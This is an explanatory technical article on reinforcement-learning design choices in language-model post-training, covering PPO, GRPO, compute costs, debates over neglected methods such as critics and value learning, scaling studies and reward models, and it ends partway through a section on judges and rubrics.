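# Reinforcement-Learning Design Choices in Language-Model Post-Training: What Is Well Explored and What Is Neglected

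## How writing text becomes a reinforcement-learning problem

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning then continues this training on a much smaller set of good answers to prompts. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The stages after pretraining are together called post-training.

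Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the results of their own actions, is much older than language models. Decades of work on games and robots have produced many methods, but language-model training uses only a small fraction of them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature one design choice at a time and finds many papers on a few methods and very few on others. Researchers disagree about whether the neglected methods are worth studying.

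Developers use reinforcement learning because supervised learning needs a correct next token at every step, and for many tasks nobody has one. For example, unit tests can show that a finished program fails, but not which token was wrong or what should replace it. The pass-or-fail result is also not differentiable, so training cannot backpropagate through it to the network.

### The decision process

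The standard formal framework is the Markov decision process, which has five parts. A state $s$ describes the agent's situation. An action $a$ is something the agent can do in that state. A transition rule $p$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward $r$ is a number the agent receives after acting. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

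Text generation fits this framework easily. Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" The state is the prompt plus every token the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which the model picks from its whole vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3). The transition appends that token to the text. The reward is zero at every step until the model writes an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. A program called a verifier then compares the answer with 408 and returns 1 if it matches or 0 if it doesn't. This single score for a finished answer is called an outcome reward. The discount factor is usually 1, so the reward doesn't shrink when it arrives later. The Markov condition holds trivially because the state contains the entire history.

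Writing text differs in two ways from most problems that reinforcement-learning researchers are used to. First, the result of each action is certain. A robot that decides to step forward may slip, but a language model that decides to write "408" always adds "408" to the text. As Yang and colleagues point out, all the randomness therefore lies in the model's own choice of tokens. A developer can also return to any earlier state by pasting the text back in, which isn't possible with a robot in mid-movement. This certainty ends once the model calls a search engine or runs code, because the tool's output then enters the text too. Second, there is little reward to learn from, since an answer of ten thousand tokens involves ten thousand decisions but receives a single number as its reward.

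Many implementations treat the whole answer, rather than each token, as a single action, so the process lasts one step, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on post-training. With one reward at the end and no discounting, both descriptions lead to the same basic update, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. They are no longer equivalent when intermediate steps are given their own rewards or value estimates.

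### Returns, values and the policy gradient

The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability; $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the end of the episode, and its horizon is the number of actions in it. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, discounted if a discount factor is in use:

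$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With one reward $R$ at the very end and $\gamma = 1$, every token in the rollout has the same return, $R$.

Two value functions average the return over all the ways a rollout might continue. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in that state. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behavior in that state.

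Suppose a model computing 17 × 24 has written "340 +" and reaches the right answer from there in 60% of attempts. Then $V = 0.6$. If the next token is "68", the success rate rises to 95%, so the token's advantage is 0.35. If it is "64", the rate falls to 5% and the advantage is −0.55. When the only reward comes at the end of the text, a token's advantage is the change it makes to the chance of success. Nobody knows these percentages during training, and much of the variety among algorithms comes from different ways of estimating them.

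The policy gradient turns an estimated advantage into a change of parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\right]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the policy's expected return, which training tries to increase, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in parameter space that most quickly increases the expression after it. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is an average over rollouts from the current policy, $T$ is the horizon, $a_t$ and $s_t$ are the action and state at step $t$, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. Lambert describes the first factor as the direction that makes the chosen token more likely and the second as a number for how good that token was. The update raises the token's probability if this number is positive and lowers it if negative.

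The policy-gradient formula requires the derivative of the model's log-probabilities but not of the reward, so the reward can come from something non-differentiable, such as a unit test. Supervised fine-tuning follows the same gradient, but on text from another source and with a weight of 1 on every token. Reinforcement learning uses text the model generated itself, with token weights that vary and can be negative.

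The oldest version, REINFORCE, puts the return $G_t$ itself in the place of $\hat{A}_t$. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, one that uses only rewards actually received by the end of the rollout. It is right on average and very noisy. If every answer earned either 100 or 101 points, REINFORCE would push hard to make every sampled answer more likely, good or bad, and the one point that matters would emerge only after a great many samples. The cure is a baseline, a reference score that the algorithm subtracts from the return. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, give the standard result: a baseline $b(s)$ that depends only on the state can cut the noise a great deal and leaves the average gradient where it was. The reason takes one line. The subtracted term averages to

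$$b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

since the probabilities always add up to 1. The natural baseline is $V(s)$, because the return minus $V(s)$ is an estimate of the advantage. The two standard algorithms for language models part ways over where to get it.

### PPO: a critic and a clipped ratio

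Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to estimate the value function alongside the policy. Training minimizes the squared error between the critic's prediction for each state and a target computed from the rollouts. PPO then usually combines the critic's predictions with the received rewards using generalized advantage estimation.

Its other component addresses the size of the updates. Rollouts are expensive, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that doing this with the plain policy gradient often produces destructively large changes. Their remedy starts from the importance ratio, the probability of an action under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that produced it:

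$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where "clip" holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ typically 0.2. Say a token had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising the probability to 0.12, and beyond that the gain is flat. If its advantage is negative, the gain stops at 0.08. The minimum makes the rule one-sided. Should an update push a good token the wrong way, down to 0.05 for instance, the unclipped term applies and the gradient can repair the damage.

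Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39, because it ended up far worse than random on one task. The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, far smaller than a language model, but researchers later applied the clipped objective to language models almost unchanged.

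The critic transferred less well to language models, where it is usually another network about the size of the policy. Lambert counts four models when PPO trains on human preferences: the policy, a reward model that scores its answers, a frozen copy of the starting policy, and the critic. The frozen copy, or reference model, is used to compute a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's token probabilities have drifted from the original ones. Liu and colleagues add that inaccurate value estimates from the critic make training unstable on long reasoning problems.

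### GRPO: the group as its own baseline

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek removed the critic. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) they gave two reasons: the memory and computation it takes, and the difficulty of learning an accurate value for every token when only the last one receives a score. Their Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the group as the baseline. For a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, each answer's advantage is

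$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and each token of the answer contributes PPO's clipped term:

$$C_{i,t} = \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

The objective subtracts a penalty from each term, averages over the tokens of an answer to give that answer's score $L_i$, and then averages over the group:

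$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G}\right], \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\left(C_{i,t}-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\right)$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio for its $t$-th token, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

A small group shows what this does. The model answers one question four times; the verifier accepts the first answer and rejects the other three. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average to 0.1875, so the population standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73. Each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some software divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, which would give +1.5 and −0.5.)

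Every token of an answer then gets that answer's number. If the right answer includes a pointless detour, the detour also gets +1.73. If a wrong answer starts with three sound steps and has an error in the fourth, all four steps get −0.58. GRPO relies on averages over many groups to distinguish sound steps from bad ones, because sound steps should appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

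If all four answers fail, the mean is 0, every deviation is 0, and the update makes no token more or less likely. Four successes have the same effect. In both cases the formula divides zero by zero, so implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to make the result zero. The training run in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, and keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Either way, the model learns nothing from a question when its answers are all right or all wrong, and the computation used to generate them is wasted. Larger groups are more likely to contain both kinds of answer. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of four contains a success about 4% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time.

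*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions. The model improved on its supervised predecessor on every benchmark tested, reaching 88.2% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 51.7% on the competition problems of MATH. Training made only one update per batch of rollouts, so the old and new policies were identical at the time of the update, the ratio between them was 1, and clipping had no effect. Run this way, GRPO is very nearly REINFORCE with a group baseline and a KL penalty, plus divisions by standard deviation and answer length, whose side effects later researchers have criticized.

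### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

The recipe developed over about three years. OpenAI's InstructGPT (March 2022) was the first large-scale use of PPO on a language model. It set a three-step pattern: fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations, training a reward model on human comparisons between answers, and using PPO to train the language model against that reward model. ChatGPT followed the same general plan. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was mainly intended to make models follow instructions and behave as people prefer.

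DeepSeek dropped the critic in early 2024 with GRPO, but at first kept a learned reward model. It used GRPO again for its general-purpose models DeepSeek-V2 and V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 popularized rewards from simple checks of correctness. Lambert (2026) describes the pipeline in the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*. A trial model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to GRPO with no supervised fine-tuning, and its reasoning helped seed the full run. R1 itself was trained in four stages: supervised training on reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, more supervised training on the best of the model's own answers, and a last round of reinforcement learning.

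Liu and colleagues list scores of 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, 71.0% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1 on AIME 2024, a demanding high-school mathematics contest. R1-Zero's score better indicates the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1's score also reflects supervised rounds of training. Liu and colleagues also describe an open debate over how far reinforcement learning extends a model's reasoning beyond what it learned in pretraining.

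When a program checks the answers, no reward model is needed. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* also omit the KL penalty, so they don't need a reference model either. PPO for RLHF uses four networks, and a setup that drops the reward model, the reference model and the value network keeps only the policy. This simplicity partly explains why the recipe spread so fast.

### What reinforcement learning now costs

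For R1, reinforcement learning was a small addition to an expensive model. It no longer is. Lambert compares the two stages for three models, in hours of work by one graphics processor:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
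| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, also reports that the reinforcement-learning run for Beam, from the American company Reflection AI, used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts. The Inkling ratio is less certain, because its maker, Thinking Machines, published how long pretraining took but not how many processors it used, so Lambert had to estimate the number. GPU-hours also somewhat overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because much of its time goes into generating rollouts, which keeps the processors less busy than pretraining does.

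Company-wide estimates show the same trend. In a chart by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reproduced by Lambert, post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company focused on scaling post-training, where the returns were better.

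Spending on reinforcement learning improves models in ways that pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, does not measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, treats reinforcement learning as the second stage of training and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. According to his figures, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The evaluation settings varied, so the exact gaps between the scores are somewhat uncertain.

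At R1's 5%, an algorithm that wasted half its rollouts added little to the bill. At Beam's ratio the same waste costs nearly as much as pretraining the model over again. So the choices inside the recipe matter more than they did when developers settled on them. These are the main ones, with the usual default for each:

| Design choice | What it settles | Usual default |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | What gets a score, from whom and when | One outcome reward per finished answer |
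| State | What the model sees when it decides | The prompt and every token since |
| Action | What counts as one decision | One token from the full vocabulary |
| Termination | When an episode ends | At the end-of-sequence token or a length limit |
| Discount | What delay costs | Nothing ($\gamma = 1$) |
| Exploration | How the model comes to try different answers | Random sampling from its own token probabilities |
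| Planning | Whether search or a learned model of the environment guides the rollout | Neither; the model writes straight through |
| Value learning | Whether the model learns values and acts on them, or learns a policy directly | A policy, by policy gradient |
| Credit assignment | How the result reaches individual tokens | Monte Carlo: every token gets the full return |
| Critic | Where the baseline comes from | The group's mean reward, with no critic |
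| Data reuse | How old a rollout may be | Fresh rollouts, soon discarded, to limit staleness (the number of updates since the model wrote them) |

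## Three views of why research is uneven

Among these eleven choices, Yang and colleagues find two crowded areas: policy gradients without a critic, and Monte Carlo credit assignment. They call three others largely unexplored. The first is value-based methods, which learn how good each action is and choose actions by those estimates. The second is off-policy actor-critic methods, which train a critic on rollouts from older or different policies. The third is bootstrapping, which updates one value estimate using another, before the final result is known.

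One table in the survey lists 21 variants of GRPO, 17 of them from 2025, while the discussion of value-based methods mentions six. Yang and colleagues found no examples of actor-critic training in the style of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm outside language modeling.

### What the map can and cannot show

Yang and colleagues' map is qualitative: they took the textbook parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm as categories and sorted papers into them by judgment. They give no search terms, inclusion criteria or counts per category, so 21 and six are just the lengths of two lists and are weak evidence of how many papers exist.

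Whether a category looks empty also depends on how it is defined. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort much of the same literature by who wrote the text the model learns from. They count supervised fine-tuning and most preference tuning as off-policy, which makes off-policy learning one of the two main branches of the field. Yang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for reinforcement learning on another policy's rollouts, but still list seven policy-gradient methods of this kind and six more for replaying old rollouts. Within off-policy learning, the gap is in training a critic on old data and using it to guide the policy, which hardly anyone does.

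Published papers are also a poor guide to what companies do. A method may be missing from the literature because nobody tried it, because it failed and nobody reported the failure, or because a company uses it without publishing it, and readers can't tell which from the papers alone.

### The gaps as missed opportunities

Value-based and actor-critic methods are less popular in language modeling, but they dominate elsewhere in reinforcement learning because plain policy gradients are so noisy. On the first view, language-model researchers have left good tools unused and should return to them.

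The neglected tools seem to address weaknesses in the usual recipe. GRPO discards each rollout after a few gradient steps, while value-based methods can keep learning from old data. GRPO also gives the same credit to a good step and a pointless detour, which a learned value function could tell apart. Yang and colleagues also trace several gaps to practical obstacles, which don't show that a method fails. A pretrained model outputs probabilities, so value learning requires either reinterpreting those outputs or adding a component. SAC-style training has to backpropagate through the critic, which takes a lot of compute when the critic is itself a large language model, though smaller critics might reduce this problem. Existing versions of SAC for discrete actions also assume far fewer choices than a vocabulary of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens.

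The heavily studied areas may be giving diminishing returns. Most GRPO variants change only one of the advantage estimate, the importance ratio and the clipping rule, although the three interact. Yang and colleagues suspect that more basic changes, such as adding bootstrapping to training, could bring larger gains than refining GRPO further.

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, similarly sees "a lot of empty space" in the open literature, in ideas he expects to matter five or more years from now. He also warns that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too expensive for most researchers. This suggests that a good idea could stay neglected for years because the people who are free to publish can't afford the decisive experiment.

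Yang and colleagues present the gaps only as candidates and caution that these "do not necessarily point to easy wins", since there are often good reasons nobody has adopted a classical technique.

### The default as a good fit

The second view takes those good reasons seriously. Classical methods solve problems that writing text mostly doesn't have.

Each new token is just added to the text, so a learned model of the environment has little to add. Resets are trivial, so a developer can sample many answers to the same prompt and use their mean reward as a direct estimate of the prompt's value. If the model solves a question half the time, the standard error of that estimate is $\sqrt{0.25/G}$ for a group of $G$ answers, which is 0.125 with 16 answers and about 0.06 with 64. A critic would have to be more accurate than this to justify the memory it uses. Yang and colleagues give resets and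 memory as the two main reasons critic-free methods became dominant.

The starting policy matters too. Many classical exploration methods were designed for agents that start by acting at random. A pretrained model usually gets some answers right before reinforcement learning begins, so ordinary sampling already finds successes to build on.

### The bandit argument

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, go further and argue that the usual formulation is hardly sequential. They compare it to a contextual bandit, a problem in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice, receives a reward and is finished. A news site faces this kind of problem when it picks one headline for each visitor.

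The argument rests on two assumptions in the standard setup, that the state consists only of the prompt and the model's past actions and that every token gets an equal share of the credit. Under these assumptions, the prompt can be treated as the state and the complete answer as a single action, as in the one-step description that many implementations already use.

The algebra is short. Take the GRPO objective, drop the KL penalty and assume that no importance ratio reaches the clipping limits. Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction $p$ of the answers in a group. The mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so each right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At the first update after sampling, when every importance ratio is 1, the gradient is

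$$\frac{1}{G}\left[\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}} g_i \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} g_i\right], \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

where $q$ is the prompt and $o_{i,<t}$ the part of answer $i$ before token $t$. Each $g_i$ is the gradient that supervised fine-tuning would use to make answer $i$ more likely. GRPO therefore fine-tunes the model on its right answers and does the reverse on its wrong ones, with weights that depend on how hard the question was.

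*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) contains a proof for a simpler case, REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. A reward of 0 removes a failed answer from the sum, leaving only the successes. The update therefore points in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on those successes, but is scaled by the fraction of answers that succeeded.

Samineni and colleagues tested whether the resemblance holds in practice. Their supervised method, filtered iterative fine-tuning, samples fresh answers from the current model, checks them, trains on them and repeats. One version trains only on right answers. Another also pushes down the wrong ones, with equal weight. They used GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four two-digit numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

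| Model and task | GRPO | Supervised, right answers only | Supervised, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.87 | 51.71 | 55.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.73 | 44.01 | 37.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.24 | 74.98 | 76.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.43 | 53.57 | 65.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GSM8K | 62.01 | 57.31 | 63.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 84.59 | 81.95 | 83.54 |
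| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 55.96 | 56.92 | 54.91 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 82.4 | not reported | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | not reported | 91.5 |

On GSM8K, the supervised method trained on both right and wrong answers stays within two points of GRPO in every comparison. On Countdown, with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO leads that method by 5.5 points, which is more than the sampling noise of a thousand-question test, and leads the version trained only on right answers by almost 18. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model isn't in the Countdown table because it scored zero before training and, with no successes to reinforce, zero after every method.

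The same analysis offers a reason why answers grow longer during training. GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one. In the Countdown runs, wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO and under the supervised method that included wrong answers in training, but not when training used only right answers. Samineni and colleagues conclude that longer answers are weak evidence of better reasoning.

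The equivalence between GRPO and the supervised method is looser than it sounds. On a question that the model solves one time in ten, GRPO gives a right answer a weight of 3 and a wrong one −0.33, while the supervised method uses 1 and −1. The supervised method also samples from the current model, relies on a verifier and learns from failures, so it has most of what separates reinforcement learning from ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier abstract of *RL in Name Only?* described a problem that "doesn't quite need the RL/GRPO apparatus". The later version refers to an on-policy variant of supervised learning, a description that is easier to defend.

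A more serious objection is that GRPO assumes equal credit, though the task doesn't require it. In the multiplication example, a single token could nearly settle the result, and an algorithm that estimates how much each token changes the chance of success can learn something that a bandit algorithm can't. VinePPO does this by restarting the model from points partway through an answer, and TEMPO by comparing answers that share a beginning. According to Yang and colleagues, such methods consistently improve on equal credit. The bandit argument therefore describes the default well but only weakly justifies it. Supporters of the first view could equally cite it as evidence that the field has barely tried reinforcement learning.

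Samineni and colleagues also ran PPO, whose critic gives different tokens different credit. It scored 81.9% and 91.8% on the two largest models, slightly below GRPO. This result favors the default, but grade-school problems have short solutions, where finer credit can help least.

### Do the details change the ceiling or only the speed?

Another defense of the default is that the algorithm is no longer the main problem. Lambert describes frontier reinforcement learning as "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem", with the learning signal coming mostly from work on data. Zhao and colleagues likewise argue that progress depends increasingly on how developers coordinate the stages of training and less on any one objective. Recent published recipes fit this account. In 2026 several developers began to train separate specialist models and then teach their skills to a single student,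 and Lambert notes that they train the specialists with older-style recipes.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide the best evidence on how much the details matter. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes, mostly by training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. For each run they fitted the pass rate on held-out problems to an S-shaped curve:

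$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half its gain, and $B$ is the steepness of the curve. The fit distinguishes changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help the model approach it sooner. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve fitted to the first half closely matched the rest.

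Khatri and colleagues started with a baseline close to GRPO and changed one thing at a time, and several changes raised the performance ceiling. The largest reported jump, from 0.52 to 0.61, came from computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision. The software that generates text and the software that trains on it give slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the importance ratio. Replacing the clipped loss also helped a lot. One alternative, CISPO, caps the importance ratio but lets every token contribute to the gradient.

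They then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. This time most runs approached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Putting back the clipped loss, for example, lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. If both curves had the same midpoint, the slower one would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its gain.

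The two sets of results probably don't contradict each other. Several ingredients seem to cure the same instability, so any one of them matters much more in an unstable recipe than in a stable one. Khatri and colleagues found that the precision fix did little for the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place, but helped again on a much larger model. Increasing scale also raised the performance ceiling, whether through longer answers, more prompts per batch or a bigger model. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

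Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, reach a similar conclusion on a smaller scale. They were responding to conflicting advice in the literature. For example, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, one successor uses that of the whole batch, and another drops the division. They tested normalization, clipping, loss averaging and the filtering of overlong answers on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and found that most of the effects depended on the setup. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 helped models that were already post-trained, but hardly helped base models and sometimes hurt them. Averaging the loss over all tokens helped base models but not the post-trained ones. Filtering out overlong answers helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens but much less with 20,000.

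Liu, Liu and colleagues found that two techniques were enough for base models: normalizing rewards with the group's mean and the batch's standard deviation, and averaging the loss over tokens. This combination, which they call Lite PPO although it has no critic, beat both GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO. They note that the results may not carry over to other model families, and they ask companies to disclose more about their training.

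Both studies support the second view on whether further refinements to GRPO matter much, but neither examined the neglected areas. Every recipe they compared is a policy gradient without a critic, and nearly all the training used mathematics problems that the model answers in a single turn. Khatri and colleagues leave denser rewards and multi-turn tasks to future work. Finding that twenty variants of one method reach about the same performance doesn't show how well a different method would perform.

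### Horizon, batch size and the cost of a rollout

On the third view, both sides are right about different tasks. The default rests on cheap sampling, and some rollouts are not cheap. Lambert shows figures from Microsoft AI for a million rollouts in one day of a production run:

| Task | Median time | Median turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
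| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

At these medians, a group of 16 answers takes about two hours of total rollout time for a mathematics question and about 25 hours for a software task. The rollouts run in parallel, but each one still costs money. A method that learns as much from four rollouts as GRPO does from 16 would save little on the mathematics question but a great deal on the software task.

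Long tasks also make a single final reward less informative. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its turns would finish a 13-turn task 88% of the time, but a 249-turn task only 8% of the time. Most groups of 16 attempts at the longer task would then contain at most one success, and giving every turn equal credit would penalize hundreds of sound turns for one bad one. Yang and colleagues lean toward this view when they discuss particular methods. They consider the default adequate for short answers with checkable results and see more use for critics in long chains of reasoning.

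Free resets also become less certain on agentic tasks. Pasting the text back restores the state of a mathematics problem, but not a file that the model has edited or a website that has since changed. Length alone doesn't cause this difficulty, since a developer can restart a 34-minute, single-turn competitive-coding rollout from any point using only the compute needed for the tokens. A method that relies on restarts may therefore help with long tasks of this kind but not with long tasks that involve changing files or websites.

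Batch size matters because a group baseline uses only the answers to one prompt, while a critic can also use what it learned from other prompts. A critic should therefore help most when groups are small. The section on critics discusses experiments that test this directly with PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes.

### What each view predicts

The three views disagree about results that experiments can measure:

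| Comparison | If the gaps are opportunities | If the default fits | If it depends on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neglected method against GRPO on short problems, at equal compute | It wins once the engineering is good enough | It ties or loses | It ties or loses |
| The same comparison on tasks of many turns | It wins | It ties or loses, because more sampling does the same job | It wins |
| The effect of larger groups and batches | Its lead survives | There is no lead to lose | Its lead shrinks |
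| What companies adopt | Neglected methods, for most training | Better data and systems around the same algorithm | Neglected methods, for long tasks only |

An equal-compute comparison has to count the compute used by any critic, extra rollouts or search, or it favors the more elaborate method. Small experiments also need care. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches can lead early in training and then fall behind. The quality of the baseline matters just as much, since one change in numerical precision can lift a GRPO-like run by nine points. A new method that beats GRPO by five points may only have been compared with an unstable version of it.

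## Reward: what is scored, by whom and when

Yang and colleagues devote most of their chapter on problem definition to reward. The state, action and transition follow almost automatically from how a language model generates text, but someone has to design the reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process that lacks a reward function. The rules of chess determine who won, but no such rules score a paragraph of advice, and even a mathematics verifier needs someone to supply the correct answers.

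### Preference models and verifiers

People struggle to give an essay a consistent mark out of ten, but they can usually pick the better of two. A reward model turns such choices into scores. Annotators compare two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$. The developer then trains a network $r_\phi(x, y)$ that outputs one number per answer, on the assumption of the Bradley–Terry model that

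$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$. It is 50% when the two answers score equally, 73% when $y_1$ scores one point higher, and 88% when $y_1$ scores two points higher. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. Reinforcement learning then uses the network's score for each new answer as the outcome reward.

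The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. This is harmless in GRPO, because the group baseline subtracts any constant the scores share. The bigger problem is that a single score doesn't show how certain the reward model is. The policy soon writes answers unlike any that annotators compared, and some of those get high scores by mistake. Yang and colleagues describe a method called PURM that learns a distribution of scores, which shows where the reward model is uncertain. They also cite evidence that a language model can replace the human annotators.

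A verifier scores outputs with coded checks instead of a learned preference model. It may match answers, run unit tests, check the format, or compare a program's structure with that of a reference solution. Comparing structure can distinguish a nearly correct program from a meaningless one. Verifiers work only on tasks where a short program can check for success.

### Judges and rubrics

Another language model can judge answers that no program can check, such as a reply to "My father has chest pain, what should I do?" Yang and colleagues list known faults of such judges, including a preference for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first. Rubrics, which spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, are meant to limit these faults by replacing one overall judgment with many small yes-or-no questions.

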